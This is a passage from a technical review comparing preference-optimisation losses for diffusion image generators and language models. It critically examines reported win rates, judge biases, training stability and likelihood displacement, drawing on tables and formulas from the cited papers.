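In *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) trace Diffusion-DPO's weakness to the direction of its KL divergence. They imagine extending DPO's choice between two images to a choice among many, all generated by the reference model for the same prompt and all with known rewards. As the number of images grows, the gradient of the loss approaches that of the forward KL divergence from RLHF's optimum to a blend of the policy and the reference model. Li and colleagues conclude that Diffusion-DPO spreads the policy over everything people might like, which dilutes the results.

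The DMPO paper illustrates this with points on a plane. The preferred points came from two overlapping clusters, with 60% from the larger one. A small model tuned with Diffusion-DPO avoided the undesirable region but spread its points fairly evenly, while one tuned with DMPO concentrated on the larger cluster. Whether that is an improvement depends on the goal, since the smaller cluster supplied the other 40% of the preferred points. The paper says that DMPO makes generators more diverse, but its results tables include no measure of diversity.

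DMPO minimises reverse KL instead. For one pair, let $q = \sigma(u)$ be the policy's implied chance that the preferred image wins. A label that is certain would make the reverse divergence infinite, so DMPO treats each label as correct with probability $1-\alpha$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DMPO}} = q\log\frac{q}{1-\alpha} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{\alpha}$$

The loss is lowest at $u = \log\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$, which is about 4.6 for $\alpha = 0.01$, the value used for most models. Differentiating both losses shows how strongly each widens the gap, before multiplying by $\beta$:

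| $u$ | Diffusion-DPO | DMPO, α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| 4.6 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.002 | −0.003 |

DMPO gives the most weight to pairs that the policy has barely separated and, like KTO, gives little to pairs that the policy ranks badly wrong. Unlike Diffusion-DPO, it also has a finite stopping point. This comes from $\alpha$ rather than from reversing the divergence, because DPO's loss with the same softened labels would have the same minimum. The experiments did not test DPO with softened labels, so they cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

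Li and colleagues state that DMPO and Diffusion-DPO have the same optimum. This is true when the rewards are known, but not when training uses individual labels from annotators who disagree. If a share $p$ of annotators prefers one image, DMPO's reward gap between the two images converges to $(2p-1)\log\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$, which has the same form as IPO's. With $\alpha = 0.01$, an 88% preference gives a gap of about 3.5, whereas the Bradley–Terry model implies a gap of 2.

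The step from whole sequences to single noise levels is also less well justified than in Diffusion-DPO. It relies on Jensen's inequality, which requires a convex loss, and with $\alpha = 0.01$ DMPO's loss is convex only for $u$ between about −0.4 and 5.6. Li and colleagues argue that $u$ stays in this range during training because it starts at zero and moves towards 4.6, but it can fall outside the range for individual pairs that the policy ranks wrongly.

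### DMPO's results

Li and colleagues tuned three generators on Pick-a-Pic v2, a dataset of about 851,000 human choices between pairs of images. They compared methods using learned scorers, which are models trained to predict how people would rate an image. The table shows how often one scorer, PickScore, gave a higher score to DMPO's image than to Diffusion-DPO's on three sets of prompts.

| Base model | Pick-a-Pic v2 | HPS v2 | PartiPrompts |
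|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 73.4% | 74.0% | 69.3% |
| SDXL | 51.5% | 51.3% | 56.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 54.5% | 52.8% | 55.4% |

The large lead on Stable Diffusion 1.5 nearly disappears on the two stronger models. For the first two models, the comparison also used the best checkpoint from the team's own DMPO runs and Diffusion-DPO checkpoints that others had released.

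Human annotators judged only the Stable Diffusion 1.5 versions. For 100 prompts, they compared DMPO's image with those from the untuned model, SFT, Diffusion-DPO and two other methods, making 1,500 judgements in all. They favoured DMPO over every alternative on overall preference, visual appeal and match to the prompt.

Fu and colleagues could not reproduce DMPO's lead over Diffusion-DPO on PickScore. They found no official code, so they wrote their own version, which may have differed from the original in some important detail. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the HPS v2 prompts, it had the same average PickScore as Diffusion-DPO and a lower one than SFT. On another scorer, ImageReward, it beat Diffusion-DPO by 0.32 to 0.17, but SFT reached 0.66. In these runs, the error on the preferred image drifted upwards under DMPO too, which is possible because DMPO's loss also depends only on the gap.

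### Diffusion-KTO, DSPO and MaPO

Diffusion-KTO applies KTO's value function to the denoising errors, so it can learn from single images that people marked good or bad, whereas Diffusion-DPO needs pairs of images ranked by preference.

DSPO, by Zhu, Xiao and Honavar (2025), tunes a diffusion model with the same kind of objective as pretraining. In pretraining, the model learns to predict noise, and this prediction is, apart from its scale, an estimate of the score, which is the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable fastest. DSPO expresses the preference as a target for the score, whereas Diffusion-DPO trains the model to classify pairs. According to Fu and colleagues, DSPO also gives the preferred image increasing weight as training proceeds, which makes it less prone to rising errors.

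MaPO removes the reference model. Its developers, who include all three of ORPO's, were concerned that the reference model's images might differ too much from those in the preference data. MaPO rewards a margin between the preferred and rejected images and gives the preferred one a fixed extra weight. Fu and colleagues measured 162 seconds per training step with MaPO and 183 with Diffusion-DPO, and MaPO's peak memory was 6% lower. These savings are modest, as they were for SimPO.

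Four papers have tested several of these methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the HPS v2 prompts. One of them, *Linear-DPO* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), is by a different team from DMPO's. The table gives average PickScores, multiplied by 100.

| Method | Li and colleagues (DMPO) | Fu and colleagues | Li and colleagues (Linear-DPO) | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 20.89 | 20.88 | 21.03 | 20.79 |
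| SFT on preferred images | 21.59 | 21.68 | 21.76 | – |
| Diffusion-DPO | 21.33 | 21.31 | 21.44 | 21.23 |
| Diffusion-KTO | 21.54 | 21.64 | 21.70 | 21.43 |
| DSPO | 21.55 | 21.68 | 21.75 | 21.43 |
| MaPO | – | 21.24 | – | – |
| DMPO | 21.95 | 21.31 | – | – |
| Each paper's new method | – | 21.72 to 21.82 | 22.13 | 22.07 |

All four papers evaluated the same released Diffusion-KTO model, but its score ranges from 21.43 to 21.70, so differences of 0.2 between papers mean little. Within each paper, Diffusion-KTO and DSPO beat Diffusion-DPO. In the papers that also tested SFT on the preferred images, neither method clearly improved on SFT.

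How well SFT works depends on the base model. Pick-a-Pic's images came from an early version of SDXL and a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, so the preferred ones are usually better than what plain Stable Diffusion 1.5 produces, but not necessarily better than SDXL's. Fu and colleagues found that SFT lowered SDXL's average PickScore from 22.90 to 22.28, while Diffusion-DPO left it almost unchanged at 22.88. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues similarly warned against training a language model to imitate responses worse than its own.

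### Protecting the preferred image

Diffusion-SDPO, Fu and colleagues' method, keeps the DPO loss but weakens the push against the rejected image whenever it would harm the preferred one. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two errors with respect to the network's output. The method multiplies the rejected image's gradient by

$$\lambda = (1-\mu)\,\frac{\|g_w\|^2}{g_w \cdot g_l}$$

and keeps $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. If the two gradients do not point in similar directions, the rejected image can do no harm and $\lambda$ is 1.

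For example, suppose training on the preferred image alone would lower its error by 1 unit, but the full push against the rejected image would add 2 units. With $\mu = 0$, the safeguard halves the push and the two effects cancel. With $\mu = 0.9$, the setting used for Diffusion-DPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5, $\lambda$ is 0.05, so the preferred image's error falls by 0.9 units.

The guarantee is only approximate because it leaves out the curvature of the loss and uses gradients with respect to the network's output in place of gradients with respect to its parameters. Using the parameter gradients gave almost the same PickScore (21.76 instead of 21.74) but lengthened each step from 184 to 314 seconds.

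The safeguard raised Diffusion-DPO's PickScore on Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 21.31 to 21.74 and DMPO's from 21.31 to 21.82. Holding $\lambda$ constant achieved more than half of Diffusion-DPO's gain. With the safeguard, Diffusion-DPO scored slightly higher than SFT on PickScore and slightly lower on ImageReward, so on this model the safeguard may mostly recover what SFT already provides. SDXL is a better test because SFT fails there. Diffusion-DPO and DMPO both reached a PickScore of 23.08 with the safeguard, above the untuned model's 22.90. The direction of the divergence seems to make little difference once training protects the preferred image.

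### Linear-DPO keeps training for longer

*Linear-DPO* offers almost the opposite diagnosis. Its argument is that DPO's weight on a pair fades once the policy has separated the two images, which suits ranking but stops an image generator from refining details. Diffusion-DPO multiplies each update by $\beta\sigma(-u)$, so with $\beta$ around 2,500 the updates are large and erratic at first and then vanish. Linear-DPO drops the outer $\beta$ and replaces the sigmoid with a straight line:

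$$\text{weight} = 0.5 - 0.2u, \quad \text{limited to between } 0.01 \text{ and } 1$$

The weight never reaches zero, so a pair always has some effect. The straight line contributes little to this, however, because the weight falls to 0.01 when $u$ is 2.45, whereas the sigmoid doesn't fall that far until $u$ is 4.6. The smaller $\beta$ probably matters more. With $\beta$ at 250 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, rather than 2,500, the same difference in errors produces a $u$ one-tenth as large.

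Linear-DPO also updates the reference model slowly, as a running average of the policy's past versions. The best setting kept 99.5% of the old reference at each update, while keeping 99% or less did worse than a fixed reference. As with PMPO's replaced reference models, this slows the policy's movement without limiting how far it can eventually get from its starting point.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, Linear-DPO's average PickScore was 22.13, compared with 21.44 for Diffusion-DPO. On SDXL the gap was smaller, at 23.32 against 23.25. Linear-DPO improved on Diffusion-DPO even though it has no safeguard for the preferred image. Diffusion-SDPO also improved on Diffusion-DPO, by limiting the influence of the rejected image. Both methods greatly change the effective size of the updates, which may explain part of their success.

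Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance*, avoid long training. They tune a copy of the model briefly with Diffusion-DPO, then use both models to generate each image. At every step, they add the difference between the two models' predictions, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the original model's prediction. They report higher rewards and more varied images than with Diffusion-DPO, though every step requires running two models.

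### Flow matching and few-step generators

Many newer generators use flow matching, in which the network learns the velocity along a straight path between noise and an image. Generation follows that velocity without adding randomness, so individual steps have no probabilities for DPO to compare. *Linear-DPO* solves this by constructing a random process with the same distribution of images at every noise level as the original process. The resulting loss has the same form as Diffusion-DPO's, but uses errors in predicted velocity instead of predicted noise.

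The team tuned Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, a flow-matching model, on 210,000 pairs from a newer dataset, HPDv3. Over 2,532 prompts, Linear-DPO beat Diffusion-DPO 64.3% of the time when scored by HPSv3, but only 56.7% when scored by PickScore. HPSv3 comes from the same project as the training data, so its scores may be higher for whichever method fits those data more closely.

The choice of data mattered at least as much as the loss. Training on Pick-a-Pic lowered the model's HPSv3 score from 12.18 to 11.59 with Diffusion-DPO and to 11.84 with Linear-DPO. Training on the newer pairs with Linear-DPO gave a score of 13.62. The paper reports two scores for Diffusion-DPO on those pairs, 12.84 and 13.27, and doesn't explain the difference.

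Without a safeguard, Diffusion-DPO can badly damage a flow-matching model. Fu and colleagues used it to tune FLUX.1-dev, which has 12 billion parameters, on 186,000 pairs. The model's score fell from 0.66 to 0.23 on GenEval, an automatic test of whether an image contains the requested objects, colours and counts. With the safeguard and the same learning rate, the score rose from 0.66 to 0.71. Without the safeguard but with one-hundredth of the learning rate, it stayed at 0.66. They reported no learning rate in between, so tuning Diffusion-DPO more carefully might have closed some of the gap.

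Few-step generators produce an image in as little as one step, so many of them have no denoising sequence to analyse. Because they are fast, *FestDPO* (Lee, Sim and colleagues, 2026) can estimate probabilities from generated images instead. For each prompt, the policy and the reference model each generate 12 images, and a pretrained image encoder converts these and the two labelled images into numerical features. A labelled image counts as probable under a model if many of that model's images have features close to its own. These estimates replace the four probabilities in the DPO loss.

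The estimates become exact only as the number of samples grows without limit, and 12 is very few for something as complex as an image, but doubling it to 24 barely changed the PickScore. Lee and colleagues also asked people to rate images for 80 prompts. Images from the base model, SDXL-Turbo, averaged 3.68 for matching the prompt and 3.15 for aesthetics. FestDPO raised these ratings to 4.20 and 3.86, while the better of two competing methods reached 3.77 and 3.29.

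### Human raters and learned scorers

FestDPO's ratings and DMPO's study on Stable Diffusion 1.5 are the only human evaluations among these results. The evidence for Diffusion-SDPO and Linear-DPO, and for DMPO on SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5, comes entirely from automatic measures.

PickScore is a particularly weak measure of these methods because its developers trained it on Pick-a-Pic, the preference dataset that most of the methods also learn from. A policy that picks up the quirks of that dataset can raise its PickScore without people liking its images more. The problem is greatest for Wang and colleagues' method, LAIR, which uses PickScore to label every training image, so its high PickScore is unsurprising. Its improvement on GenEval, from 42% to 51% with Stable Diffusion 1.5, is more informative because GenEval was not used for labelling.

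Scorers can also give different results for the same images. On SDXL with the HPS v2 prompts, DMPO beat Diffusion-DPO 72% of the time according to the HPS v2 scorer, 51% according to PickScore and 43% according to an aesthetic scorer. The choice of scorer can therefore change which method appears better. These studies include no human comparison of DMPO, Diffusion-SDPO and Linear-DPO with one another, so their ranking remains unknown, even on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

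## How the methods compare in output quality when tuned equally

Most of the win rates in the earlier sections come from papers that introduced a new method and compared it with older ones. Some tuned the older methods carefully, but others copied earlier scores or used settings that suited only the new method. Gorbatovski and colleagues removed much of this imbalance by training models with eight different losses in the same way and searching for good settings for each.

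### One procedure for eight losses

DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise losses. Gorbatovski and colleagues class the other four, APO-zero, NCA, ASFT and Cal-DPO, as pointwise. ASFT (aligned supervised fine-tuning) uses the same odds as ORPO, but raises the preferred response's odds and lowers the rejected one's in separate terms. Cal-DPO (calibrated DPO) adds a fixed target for each log-ratio to DPO's loss, so it is a mixture of the two types. The study did not include KTO, PMPO or VAR.

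Each run began with SFT and then applied one loss to a fixed set of preference pairs. For chat, the team trained Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on 208,000 UltraChat conversations and then on 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs. The team also trained the 3B model to summarise Reddit posts, and trained Qwen2.5 7B and 14B on 53,000 pairs of maths solutions.

The search covered at least six values of $\beta$ for each method and up to four learning rates, from $3 \times 10^{-7}$ to $1 \times 10^{-6}$. In IPO and Cal-DPO, $\beta$ sets the targets, and in the other six losses it scales the score. ORPO and ASFT normally have no $\beta$, so the team added one. Tuning it raised ORPO's win rate by 7 points on summaries and 3.5 on chat, and ASFT's by 43 points on summaries and 8 on chat.

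On the 8B model, DPO worked best with $\beta = 0.003$, far below the usual 0.1. At that value, an 88% preference corresponds to a log-ratio gap of 667, compared with 20 at $\beta = 0.1$. A comparison that runs DPO only at 0.1 could therefore understate DPO's quality.

This search was still slightly unequal. On the 8B model, the team tried only one learning rate for SimPO and skipped the lowest rate for DPO and IPO. APO-zero, NCA and Cal-DPO did best at the lowest rate tested, while DPO and IPO did best at the highest, so a wider search might have improved all five.

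### ORPO with a separate SFT stage

Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback with ORPO in its original one-stage form and got a length-controlled win rate of 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2. Running SFT first and then ORPO's preference term alone raised this to 24.1%, compared with 23.4% for DPO. That difference is within the margin of error, and DPO scored higher on both the raw win rate (20.0% to 17.8%) and Arena-Hard (17.5% to 15.3%).

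Running SFT first was not enough by itself, as ORPO scored only 13.4% when its loss still included the SFT term. The team points out that the preference term already raises the probability of the preferred response, so the SFT term may be redundant. The SFT stage can also be short, as the methods reached at least 95% of their full-data scores with only 10% of the UltraChat data.

### Pairwise and pointwise losses

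The table shows each method's result at its best settings. The summarisation column gives the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the model's summary to a reference summary, and the AlpacaEval 2 columns give length-controlled win rates. The maths column gives the average percentage of correct answers on six benchmarks.

| Method | Type | Summaries, 3B | AlpacaEval 2, 3B | AlpacaEval 2, 8B | Arena-Hard, 8B | Maths, 14B |
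|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 35.6 | 5.0 | 10.3 | 2.6 | 24.0 |
| DPO | pairwise | 91.2 | 11.4 | 26.8 | 19.0 | 32.8 |
| IPO | pairwise | 91.4 | 11.2 | 28.2 | 19.1 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | pairwise | 91.6 | 10.6 | 27.7 | 21.5 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | pairwise | 90.2 | 10.7 | 28.3 | 20.9 | 32.8 |
| APO-zero | pointwise | 92.6 | 10.4 | 23.2 | 17.3 | 30.8 |
| NCA | pointwise | 91.8 | 10.3 | 23.2 | 15.1 | 30.8 |
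| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 91.4 | 10.6 | 23.2 | 15.2 | 31.0 |
| ASFT | pointwise | 87.2 | 10.6 | 20.8 | 13.5 | 30.8 |

Seven of the eight methods were nearly tied on summarisation. They scored within 2.4 points of one another, and the margin of error is about 2.5 points with 500 comparisons per method.

On the 8B model, all four pairwise losses beat all four pointwise losses on every measure. Gorbatovski and colleagues checked this with a permutation test. Of the 70 ways to split eight methods into two groups of four, the pairwise–pointwise split produced the largest gap, so $p = 1/70 \approx 0.014$, the smallest value the test can give. This value applies to the grouping of these eight methods and does not measure how much the results would change if the team repeated the training.

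The 3B results were less clear. The pairwise losses led by about 1.5 points on raw win rate and Arena-Hard, again with $p = 0.014$. But their lead in length-controlled win rate was only 0.5 points ($p = 0.057$), and the pairwise and pointwise losses scored practically the same on MT-Bench ($p = 0.44$). Mistral 7B followed the same pattern as the 8B Llama model, with every pairwise loss ahead of every pointwise one on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

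The cleanest comparisons are between losses that share a score and differ only in whether they are pairwise or pointwise. ORPO (pairwise) and ASFT (pointwise) both use the odds, and ORPO scored 7.5 points higher on the 8B model. The team also built a pairwise and a pointwise loss from each of two other published scores. In maths, the pairwise versions led by 2.4 and 0.9 points at 14 billion parameters, but by only 0.2 and 0.3 points at 7 billion.

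The maths results also conflict with the finding by Chen and colleagues that NCA improves reasoning much more than DPO. Both groups used UltraInteract, though with different base models. When both methods were tuned equally, DPO beat NCA by 1.6 points at 7 billion parameters and 2.0 at 14 billion. DPO's failures in the earlier experiments may therefore have been due more to its settings than to its loss.

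Among the pairwise losses, only 1.4 points separate the best and worst AlpacaEval 2 scores on the 8B model. SimPO leads DPO by less than one point, compared with 4 to 6 points in Meng and colleagues' experiments. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) also compares methods using the same base model and data. SimPO raised the average score on 11 standard benchmarks by 5.2 points, about one point less than DPO did.

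### Shifting all the scores for a prompt

Gorbatovski and colleagues trace the difference between the two types to the average level of the scores for each prompt. Suppose the preferred response has a score of 3 and the rejected one has a score of 1, with $\beta = 1$. DPO's loss is $-\log \sigma(2) \approx 0.13$. It depends only on the gap between the scores, so it stays the same if both fall by 2. ASFT's loss is $-\log \sigma(3) - \log \sigma(-1) \approx 1.36$ before the fall and 0.63 after it. Training with ASFT therefore pushes the two scores down together, even though the policy already ranks the pair correctly.

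In this account, pointwise losses use part of the model's capacity for such shifts, which leaves less for pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. This should do the most harm on tasks of intermediate difficulty, because the model has enough capacity for both on easy tasks and too little to make the shifts on very hard ones.

The team tested the idea on tiny networks that learned to rank pairs of numbers. In one version of the task, they added 0.9 to both numbers for about half of the prompts, which changed the average level but not the ranking. They trained each configuration 1,000 times with different random seeds. All the losses were equally accurate without this bias. When the bias was added and the network had three hidden units, the pointwise losses removed more of it and were less accurate than the pairwise ones. The difference was unclear with one unit and disappeared with more than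 four.

They also measured how much of the variation in the real models' scores came from differences between prompts. On the 8B model, this share was higher after pairwise training, as the account predicts, but the 3B results were mixed.

The account is plausible, but the evidence for it is fairly thin. The researchers had no separate measure of difficulty, so they could only call a task easy, intermediate or hard after seeing the results. The bias added in the toy task was designed to be irrelevant to the ranking, so removing it could not help. They leave open whether removing such bias from a real model would help, and they do not extend the account to on-policy training.

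### Traces inside the model

Methods with similar scores could still change the inside of a model differently. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, looked for such differences after tuning three instruction-following models with six methods. They tuned the models on UltraFeedback using LoRA, which saves computing resources by training only small add-on matrices.

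Their main tool was a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activations for two responses to predict which one the annotator preferred. High accuracy means that information about the preference is easy to read from the activations, though the model may not act on it. The table gives the probe's best accuracy in each model, along with MT-Bench scores for Llama.

| Method | Probe, SmolLM3 3B | Probe, Llama 3.2 3B | Probe, Qwen3 4B | MT-Bench, Llama |
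|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 76.6 | 84.4 | 89.0 | 6.33 |
| DPO | 76.7 | 80.3 | 84.7 | 6.45 |
| ORPO | 76.9 | 78.6 | 85.4 | 2.12 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 84.7 | 89.0 | 6.23 |
| SimPO | 76.6 | 84.6 | 89.1 | 6.62 |
| GRPO | 81.8 | 94.6 | 94.8 | 6.36 |
| KTO | 92.2 | 95.8 | 97.0 | 6.31 |

KTO and GRPO made preferences easier to read in all three models, while PPO and SimPO had almost no effect on this. DPO and ORPO made them harder to read in Llama and Qwen3 but not in SmolLM3. To see why, Sinha and colleagues trained crosscoders, which describe the activations of the original and tuned models with one shared set of features. DPO had changed the direction of many shared features, while ORPO had weakened many of them.

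The methods had different effects on the models, but the loss functions may not be the cause. The researchers did not run a common search for settings, and they trained ORPO at ten times DPO's learning rate, which could explain its collapse on MT-Bench. They credit KTO's result to a heavier weight on bad responses, but their listed settings weight good and bad responses equally. KTO also trained on its own version of UltraFeedback. According to the paper, the probe's pairs came from the "corresponding" data, so the probe's task may have been easier for some methods than for others. In the crosscoders, about 95% of the features were inactive by the end of training, so the comparison of features covers only the remaining 5%.

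The traces also had little to do with output quality. On Llama, KTO raised the probe's accuracy by 11 points but barely changed the MT-Bench score. SimPO had the highest MT-Bench score and did not affect the probe's accuracy.

### On-policy methods, new domains and safety

Gorbatovski and colleagues tested only offline methods. Raheja and Pochhi give a theoretical reason why on-policy methods might do better when the data are narrow. DPO needs data that cover the responses of every policy that training might consider, while PPO needs coverage only of the best policy's responses because it can generate and score new responses. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* cites studies in which carefully tuned PPO matched or beat DPO on difficult tasks.

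Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, compared three offline methods with PPO and GRPO on familiar and unfamiliar kinds of prompt. In one test, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on preferences about summaries of Reddit posts, then had it summarise both Reddit posts and news articles. GPT-5-nano compared the results with human-written summaries. The table also shows how much 16 summaries of the same news article varied in meaning, with higher numbers indicating more variety.

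| Method | Win rate, Reddit | Win rate, news | Variety, news |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 59.6 | 36.1 | 0.46 |
| DPO | 89.9 | 58.1 | 0.24 |
| KTO | 81.1 | 51.1 | 0.41 |
| ORPO | 61.0 | 35.3 | 0.32 |
| PPO | 44.3 | 59.7 | 0.21 |
| GRPO | 62.6 | 58.8 | 0.35 |

DPO, PPO and GRPO finished within 2 points of one another on news in Karouzos and colleagues' comparison. DPO's win rate fell by 32 points from Reddit to news, and GRPO's by only 4, because DPO did so much better on Reddit. Karouzos and colleagues instead conclude from DPO's larger drop that offline methods specialise too much in the training domain. The results also do not show that on-policy training generally produces more varied summaries, since PPO's varied least and KTO's varied most among the preference methods.

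The methods behind these results were also not tuned equally. Each had one fixed setting, and KTO's learning rate was less than a tenth of DPO's, although Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend a higher rate for KTO than for DPO.

To test safety, the researchers trained the models on preferences about cybercrime prompts, then tested them on prompts about violence and physical harm, using an OpenAI moderation tool to check the responses. Without SFT, KTO raised OLMo 3 7B's share of unflagged responses from 48% to 76%, while DPO raised it to 58%. On Llama, KTO reached 71% without SFT but only 36% when SFT on the cybercrime data came first, so the order of training mattered at least as much as the loss. A useless reply can also pass the moderation check, so these scores do not show whether the models stayed helpful.

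Changing the data often had a larger effect than changing the method. A further experiment used news summaries written by Llama 3.3 70B as the preferred responses and the original human-written summaries as the rejected ones. DPO's win rate on news rose to 78.5% and KTO's to 83.0%, but plain SFT on the same Llama summaries reached 83.4%. For safety, the equivalent data brought nearly every method above 95% on violence prompts. One exception was OLMo with DPO, which fell from 96% after SFT to 63%.

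### What a judge's preference measures

The new summaries were more repetitive, which the win rates did not capture. Variety fell to about 0.07 for the offline methods, and about 10% of DPO's summaries followed a fixed template that began "The article discusses". The judge compared one summary at a time with a human-written one, so it could not detect repetition across summaries.

A large difference in win rate is reasonable evidence that users would prefer one chatbot's answers to another's. In a small check on 60 questions from each of two advice forums, Karouzos and colleagues' judge agreed with individual annotators 62% to 80% of the time. The annotators agreed with one another 69% of the time on one forum and 77% on the other. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) reports a correlation of 0.81 between models' scores on Arena-Hard and their ratings from users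 on Chatbot Arena.

A higher Arena-Hard score is much weaker evidence that a model is more accurate or safer. For the same models, Arena-Hard's correlation was 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, two sets of tests with known answers. When Feuer and colleagues asked four judges to rate separate qualities as well as the whole response, the style rating correlated almost perfectly with the overall verdict. The average correlation was 0.88 for correctness and 0.73 for safety. These correlations don't prove that style caused the verdicts, because a favourable overall verdict may raise a judge's ratings of every quality.

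A second experiment was more direct. The researchers altered one model's answers and measured how far its Arena-Hard score fell:

| Change to every answer | Fall in score |
|---|---|
| Blander, more repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Much shorter | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

A preference method could therefore gain far more on this benchmark by improving tone and length than by correcting errors. The judge was GPT-4o mini, and newer judges may notice more mistakes, but other work has found related weaknesses. *Judging the Judges* (2024) reports that judges recognise correct answers more reliably than wrong or incomplete ones. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges were generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, but better at spotting explicit harm such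 as violence. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) cites an experiment in which a "null model" that gave the same output to every prompt achieved surprisingly high win rates on some benchmarks.

The wording of the judge's instructions also affects the results. Karouzos and colleagues trained a model on engineers' answers and tested it on cooking questions, which it tended to answer like an engineer. When they told the judge to penalise answers in the wrong style for the forum, DPO's win rate fell from 61.5% to 57.6%. Gorbatovski and colleagues' maths tests avoid these problems because each answer is either right or wrong, but a model's honesty and its responses to harmful requests need separate tests.

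## How the methods compare in training stability

Gorbatovski and colleagues compared each method at its best settings, so they did not measure how easily training fails at other settings. Researchers have studied four failures closely: likelihood displacement, over-optimisation, misspecification (the policy cannot represent the preferences it should learn) and poor coverage (the data leave out responses that matter).

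### Likelihood displacement

DPO and IPO allow displacement because they constrain only the gap between two log-ratios. In the three-response example, suppose annotators prefer B to A and never judge C. A policy that doubles B's probability (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) has the same loss as one that halves it and raises C's (0.05, 0.15, 0.8).

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (*Unintentional Unalignment*, 2024) call displacement benign when the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic when they are much worse. They used DPO to train small models on a single prompt with one-word answers. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" reduced the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but variants such as "yes" gained probability. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" reduced the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 and sharply increased that of "Yes".

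This happens because a language model scores each word by comparing the word's vector with the model's internal state. Suppose the vectors were single numbers, with −2 for "Never", −1 for "No" and +1 for "Yes". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the state by the difference between their vectors, +1. The scores then change by −2 for "Never", −1 for "No" and +1 for "Yes". The gap between "No" and "Never" widens, as the loss requires, but only the score for "Yes" rises.

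For longer responses, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

where $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the model's internal states over the preferred and rejected responses. They trained models on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores. The higher the score, the more the preferred responses' probabilities fell, while pairs with the lowest scores made them rise. The number of edits separating the two texts did not predict displacement.

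Displacement can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two responses to each of a set of unsafe requests, and a judge model preferred refusals. In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. DPO on these pairs cut the refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected scores raised the refusal rate, and did so more effectively than adding an SFT term to the loss. Low-scoring pairs tend to contain one refusal and one compliant answer, so discarding pairs of two refusals or two compliant answers might work nearly as well.

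Razin and colleagues' theory covers DPO, IPO and REBEL and extends to SimPO, but they left KTO, ORPO and SPPO to future work. The losses of NCA and SPPO discourage displacement.

A fall in probability is not always harmful. Developers often train the reference model on the preferred responses, and the average log-ratio of those responses tends to fall as the policy moves away from the reference model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that win rates rose at first as these log-ratios fell, and declined only after a larger fall. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, add that when both recorded responses are mediocre, lowering their probability can raise that of better responses, provided the policy generalises correctly.

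### Losses that protect the preferred response

DPO's loss depends on logarithms, so cutting the rejected response's probability from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers the loss as much as raising the preferred response's from 0.05 to 0.5. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, limit what training can gain from the rejected response. Their method, Bounded-DPO, replaces its probability under the policy with a mixture:

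$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BDPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\beta$ scales the log-probabilities, as in DPO. However rare the rejected response becomes, the mixture stays above $1-\lambda$ times its reference probability.

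Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, use an explicit penalty instead:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Suan}} = -\log \sigma\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} + \tau\right) + \beta \sum_{y \in \{y_w,\, y_l\}} \log\cosh\left(\frac{a(x,y)}{2}\right)$$

where $a(x,y)$ is the log-ratio. In Suan, $\beta$ weights the penalty, which grows when either response's probability moves away from its reference value in either direction. The positive $\tau$ weakens the push on pairs that the policy already ranks correctly.

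Unlike DPO, both losses favour the policy that raises B. With $\beta = 1$, $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\tau = 1$, they also make the policy that favours C worse than no training:

| Probabilities of A, B and C | DPO loss | Bounded-DPO loss | Suan loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 (reference model) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
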